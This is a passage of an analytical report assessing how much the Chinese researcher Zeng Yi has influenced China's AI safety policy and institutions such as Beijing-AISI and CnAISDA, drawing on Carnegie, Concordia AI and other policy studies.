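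Concordia thought the report "could shape" the views of the CAC, which organises the conference. It also noticed that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI and do not address its safety. It concluded that experts rather than top leaders were driving the discussion of AI safety, which seems right for 2025.

Concordia AI reported in a newsletter headline in September 2026, ten months after Zeng's report, that China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Zeng may have strengthened official interest in these dangers, but his report can't have started it. The national cybersecurity standards committee had already listed both in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which it released at a CAC event in September 2024, fourteen months before the report.

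### How far to trust Concordia

Concordia is based in Beijing and works in the field it reports on. It describes itself as independent, with no government funding, and discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It has served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of a government-backed industry alliance. Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the 2024 edition, was also on the writing team of the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio chairs, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, was one of only three Chinese figures who signed the Manhattan Declaration, a call for worldwide scientific cooperation on AI, in September 2024. The other two were Zeng and the founder of Alibaba Cloud. The newsletter then reported on the declaration.

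Because of this closeness, Concordia knows who Zeng's deputy is and what officials left out of a conference summary. The closeness also gives it a reason to be polite about colleagues, and because it promotes international cooperation, it has a reason to stress Chinese concern about AI risk. Its 2024 review of expert opinion deliberately focused on people worried about frontier risks, so it can't show how common Zeng's views are among Chinese scientists. But Concordia also publishes facts that weaken its case, such as the leaders' silence at the World Internet Conference. Its information about posts, dates and documents deserves more trust than its evaluative descriptions.

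### CASIA as a developer of technology

American security analysts have studied brain-inspired AI, the field in which Zeng made his career. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers it together with the mapping of neural connections and brain-computer interfaces. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) returns to the subject and is about monitoring China's paths to "general" AI. The Chinese state took an interest in the field before it had an AI policy. Hannas and Chang trace Chinese work linking neuroscience and AI back to at least 1999, and note that a national science plan of 2006 put brain science among its top research priorities. AI did not appear in a ministry notice until 2015. Officials could therefore have had reasons to know a brain-inspired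 AI researcher well before he wrote about ethics.

Other accounts concern surveillance. *Eyes Wide Open*, a 2021 report by Stoff and Tiffert for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, uses CASIA as its case study of the ethical risks in research collaboration with China. Stoff and Tiffert attribute to CASIA a "key supporting role" in the country's public security and surveillance apparatus, and examine its mission, research output, spin-off companies and partnerships. They also criticize foreign partners, who they think set up such collaborations without adequate awareness of the possible harm. CASIA does not appear to have replied publicly.

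*Five Companies Affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences Institute of Automation*, from Senator Blackburn's office, relies on the Hoover report, so it isn't independent confirmation. It proposes five firms for the Entity List, which the US government uses to restrict exports. One of them, Vistek, advertised its video analysis as "widely used in state security affairs" and said its "safe city" products served anti-terrorism work in Xinjiang. These claims show what kind of customer Vistek wanted, though companies exaggerate in their advertising.

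The evidence is firmer for Watrix, a company that identifies people by their gait, because it comes from CASIA's parent body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A 2018 article on the academy's website reported that CASIA had incubated the company, that public security officials had tested its product for more than 1,000 hours, and that the product had helped detect more than 20 cases. The chief executive, Huang Yongzhen, said it could scan an hour of video within ten minutes with 94% accuracy. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix*, Huang was a researcher at the academy until 2016, when he left to co-found the firm, and he traced the idea to an American military research programme.

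Less than seven months after the academy's article, CASIA endorsed the Beijing AI Principles, which include a commitment to privacy. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) lists CASIA among the bodies that jointly released them. The police trials are a concrete example of what made TechNode doubt such statements. Zeng's own research is of a different kind, and the trials are not evidence about it. But they do mean that CASIA's links with the state run partly through companies that sell to the police, and those links don't show that officials listen to the institute on ethics.

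## What studies of Chinese policymaking say about his influence

### Working backwards from the rules

To look for influence, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, starts with a finished Chinese regulation, picks out its terms and requirements, and traces each one back to the people who first proposed it. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) calls this reverse engineering and combines it with a four-layer model of Chinese policymaking called the "policy funnel".

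The first layer consists of real-world events that create a problem, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. The second is the outlook of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, which determines how officials understand the problem and which answers they won't consider. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over what to do. In the fourth, party and state agencies draft rules and bargain over them. Proposals often move back and forth between layers. Sheehan thinks most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two layers, and sees no sign that Xi manages the details himself. That leaves room for outside experts such as Zeng, who would belong to the world of ideas.

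Sheehan singles out two institutions, CAICT and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. He also names four scholars as particularly notable: the law professor Zhang Linghan; Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who studies delivery workers; and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. He doesn't mention Zeng or CASIA anywhere in the text. The names are examples, so Zeng's absence proves little. But Xue chaired the governance expert committee while Zeng was a member, so membership was evidently not enough to put a scholar on Sheehan's list.

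Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, applied the method to the first two binding rules, on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images and sound that AI generates or alters. He traced several provisions to particular outsiders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of food-delivery workers who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet an algorithm's deadlines. It drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, including Sun. A public outcry followed, and within a year the CAC's draft rules required companies to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who took part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for this provision.

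The term "deep synthesis" came from the technology company Tencent, whose research institute promoted it in May 2020 as a less alarming alternative to "deepfakes". State media had never used it before. By January 2022 it was in the title of a draft regulation, though Sheehan calls it a mystery how it got there. He also leaves open the origin of the algorithm registry, in which companies must file details of their systems. The idea may have come from the law professor Liu Deliang, who called for a registry in 2016, or from a similar directory in New York City, which an expert consulted by the CAC had pointed to. Zeng and CASIA do not appear in this paper either, so Sheehan does not suggest Zeng as even a possible source of any provision.

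### Why an adviser to MOST might be missing

The simplest explanation is that Zeng advised MOST, while the CAC drafted the binding rules and then brought in other agencies to co-sign them. In Sheehan's account, MOST played a secondary role and signed neither of the first two. It mainly handles research and development, so it was an unlikely regulator of news feeds. Sheehan thought in 2023 that its role might grow again as regulators turned to how developers train their models.

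The CAC asked outsiders for help because few of its own staff knew the technical and legal details. It may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and some of them write parts of the text. Their names are not always public, so Zeng could have been one of them. However, the choice of experts depends partly on which CAC bureau leads the work, and both of the early rules appear to have come from its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law. A legal bureau seems more likely to have consulted a law professor than a brain-modeling researcher like Zeng.

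For technical advice the CAC turned in early 2019 to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT leads in practice. The alliance set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. CAICT ran it with Zhejiang University and an information institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The academy therefore had a part in preparing the rules, but through a sister institute of CASIA. (Sheehan's 2024 paper also places Sun Ping at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, apparently by mistake for the separate Academy of Social Sciences, which could lead a reader to give CASIA's parent body too much credit.)

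Both of Sheehan's papers concentrate on rules about online content and algorithms, which grew out of the party's worries about a news app and a face-swapping video. An ethics and safety specialist would be unlikely to feature in that history. Sheehan also leaves out local government measures, the level at which Beijing-AISI works. His papers make it unlikely that Zeng had a large part in the CAC's first rules, but they have little bearing on whether he influenced anything else.

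### The 2021 Ethical Norms

Sheehan's work mentions Zeng's committee but not Zeng himself. Sheehan's table of significant AI governance documents lists the committee's 2019 principles and its Ethical Norms of September 2021. The norms are the committee's best claim to have influenced state policy.

One of the six norms includes a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, identifies this as the first hint that concerns about frontier AI safety were entering policy discussion. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's position on international governance, which used nearly identical wording. Sheehan concludes that the initiative echoed the committee's language and made it a principle of the top leadership. If he is right, the president adopted a phrase that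 a panel of academics and company representatives had introduced two years earlier, which would be more influence than most advisory committees can show.

The phrase is much less distinctive than "deep synthesis", though. Diplomats had argued for years about human control of autonomous weapons, so the people who wrote Xi's initiative could have found it elsewhere. Party leaders had also long wanted AI to be "controllable". Sheehan thinks they meant national security and China's own command of the technology, rather than keeping machines under their operators' control. But an official who read the committee's sentence in that older sense would have had no reason to object.

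Even if the committee was the source, Zeng might not deserve the credit. Carnegie's researchers connect the norms with Xue, who chaired it. Zeng did have an unusually clear record on the subject by 2021, since the Beijing AI Principles had mentioned superintelligence in 2019, whereas the warnings they cite from Xue date from 2023 and later. That makes Zeng a plausible author of the sentence. But another member, Huang Tiejun, has also expressed concern about extreme risks, and an ethics committee could have agreed on human control without much persuasion.

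MOST's ethics work also reached China's top leadership through rules on ethics in science and technology. The ministry published a draft in July 2021 that listed AI among three areas of particular concern, and the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a version as their own in March 2022. Zeng had belonged to the AI group of the national science ethics committee since 2020, so he may have had a chance to comment, but Sheehan does not discuss who contributed.

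Sheehan's August 2024 article on extreme risks never mentions Zeng, who had briefed the UN Security Council a year earlier. It describes the parts played by Gao Wen, Andrew Yao, Xue, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen. Extreme risks are Zeng's own subject, so the topic doesn't explain his absence, as it might for the CAC's rules. A short article can't include everyone, but Sheehan chose people partly for their standing with officials, such as Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Sheehan also argues that senior academics have a stronger voice in policy in China than in the United States, because they tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. That is a reason to take Zeng's committee seat seriously, even if Sheehan had others in mind.

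### How China got a counterpart to the safety institutes

Zeng has a much larger part in the history of CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), written for Carnegie, reconstructs that history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. It traces the institute's origins to the worries of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced their own institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, some leading Chinese experts began to want one too. Over the following year, several groups seemed to be competing for the role.

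| Date | What happened | Zeng's known part |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcome the idea of a Chinese institute | Announces a "Chinese AI Safety Network" |
| July 2024 | The party's Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy, calls for a system to supervise AI safety; Shanghai bodies open a safety governance laboratory | None known |
| September 2024 | Beijing city bodies set up Beijing-AISI | Leads it, and shows a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" |
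| February 2025 | CnAISDA appears at the Paris AI Action Summit | Profiled by Carnegie as one of four notable figures involved in building it |

Zeng's first attempt, the Chinese AI Safety Network, did not impress outsiders. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Elmgren and Guest (2024) noted that the network's homepage had no Chinese version and only linked to work its members had already done. They also thought the network lacked close ties to the government. Zeng had called it "complementary" to the safety institutes, so he may not have meant it as a national institute. Beijing-AISI looked more like a bid for that role, and Elmgren and Guest took its English abbreviation as a sign that it aimed to do the work of a national institute.

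The most interesting evidence is Zeng's UN slide, which used the English name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" five months before CnAISDA's launch. DigiChina translates CnAISDA's Chinese name in exactly the same words. A website with the same Chinese name was also online by September 2024, but it named no people or organisations. Zeng may have proposed the network and its name, or others may have already been planning it and he knew. "Development and safety" is a standard official pairing, so part of the match could be chance, but "research network" is more specific. The slide makes it very likely that he was close to the discussions, but it does not show that he was leading them. Similarly, Liu Deliang's early call for an algorithm registry does not show that the CAC got the idea from him.

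By the time of the launch, other people had more prominent roles than Zeng. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue leads, hosted the Paris event with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao leads. According to Concordia AI, Xue introduced CnAISDA and Yao gave the keynote, while Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, explained its purpose at another event in the city. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues call the university its "intellectual and organizational nucleus" and mention Zeng as an example of expertise from elsewhere.

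CASIA is one of CnAISDA's eight founding members, with Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, CAICT and an industrial research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Zeng's Beijing-AISI is not a member, which was probably a defeat for its bid for a national role. But CnAISDA's website has featured both Zeng and Wei Kai, his deputy at Beijing-AISI, among its leaders, so the two men who run the city institute have a place in the national network through CASIA and CAICT. Because CnAISDA is a network, the government did not have to choose a single institute for the national role, and Shanghai's new laboratory did not get that role to itself either.

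### What CnAISDA does at home

CnAISDA has done very little within China so far. The British institute began with £50 million a year and grew to over 100 full-time staff, but Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and no Chinese version of its website. Elmgren and Guest had counted the same gap against Zeng's network, so it was perhaps weaker evidence than they thought. CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes, and it may also advise the government. It does not test models, although CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Lab do.

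The document its organisers presented in Paris is more ambitious. It proposes agreed thresholds that would give early warning of AI systems able to cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, and that the international community be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. Zeng had been calling for attention to such risks for years, but so had Yao and Xue. The document contains only proposals for cooperation between countries and does not bind Chinese companies.

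Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group may nonetheless be influencing China's leaders. Their evidence is a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The session followed the group's launch in Paris, but official interest in AI safety predates the group. The party had called for AI safety supervision in July 2024, and Concordia reports that a revised national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor on 25 February 2025, two weeks after the launch. Work on such a plan must have begun long before. The individual scientists could have had some influence earlier, through their own contacts, but the study session is poor evidence of that.

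As their own test, Carnegie's researchers proposed looking for serious engagement by top leaders and concrete commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) reported the result in October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign again. Premier Li Qiang used his speech to back a new World AI Cooperation Organization. By then, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had confirmed that CnAISDA had government support. The three researchers still judged that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action against global-scale risks.

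### How highly the analysts rate Zeng

All of these analysts put Zeng behind Xue and Yao. Carnegie's summary of the CnAISDA paper names Fu, Yao and Xue as "key policy entrepreneurs", people outside the formal decision-making posts who work to get an idea or institution adopted. The AI Frontiers article describes what each of those three contributes in a sentence and puts Zeng last in a list of "other leaders".

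The studies differ on whether Zeng belongs among the leading figures. Sheehan leaves him out of all three pieces. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest listed his network and Beijing-AISI under "other" institutions, outside the five they recommended to foreign governments. Eight months later, they and Singer profiled him alongside Fu, Yao and Xue. Timing explains part of the change. Beijing-AISI was about a month old when the first study came out, and Elmgren and Guest expected that it might become a good partner later. The studies also had different aims, since the first was meant to identify institutions that foreigners could work with and the second to identify people who had helped to create one.

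The Carnegie profile of Zeng has less detail than its place in the paper suggests. Most of it concerns his international work: the UN advisory body, the Security Council, the statement on extinction and a contribution to the International AI Safety Report. The domestic part mentions Beijing-AISI, which "appears to" evaluate Chinese models, and his seat on the governance expert committee. For the committee seat, the researchers cite a Chinese article from March 2025 in which someone other than Zeng still described him as a member. Xue's profile connects him with two documents, the Ethical Norms and a 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, of which he was lead drafter. Singer and colleagues also call Xue an important adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. They don't name any document that Zeng drafted for the government or any senior official he advises.

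The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small circle of people produced them. Elmgren and Guest wrote or co-wrote three of them. Their 2024 study used Sheehan's series and Concordia's reports to find institutions, though it also drew on searches of Chinese websites and government documents. Sheehan commented on drafts of that study and the Carnegie paper on CnAISDA. If Sheehan underestimated Zeng in 2023, the others could easily have adopted his view. But their own interviews and Chinese sources also led them to Tsinghua.

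There is less evidence for 2026. MIRI's July memo names only Xue, Zeng and Yao as CnAISDA's leadership, which moves Zeng from last place to the top three. It adds nothing about what he does there, so it is weak evidence that his standing has risen. CnAISDA itself may matter less than it did. The 2025 newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation announced by Li Qiang would replace CnAISDA as China's main international vehicle for AI safety governance. If so, Zeng would have helped build a body that soon lost its main function. His position in Beijing looks more secure. According to Liu Chao Lab, the city included CASIA's superalignment laboratory in a group of institutions working on AI safety governance. Beijing-AISI answers to a municipal bureau, so neither it nor the laboratory depends on what happens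 to the national network.
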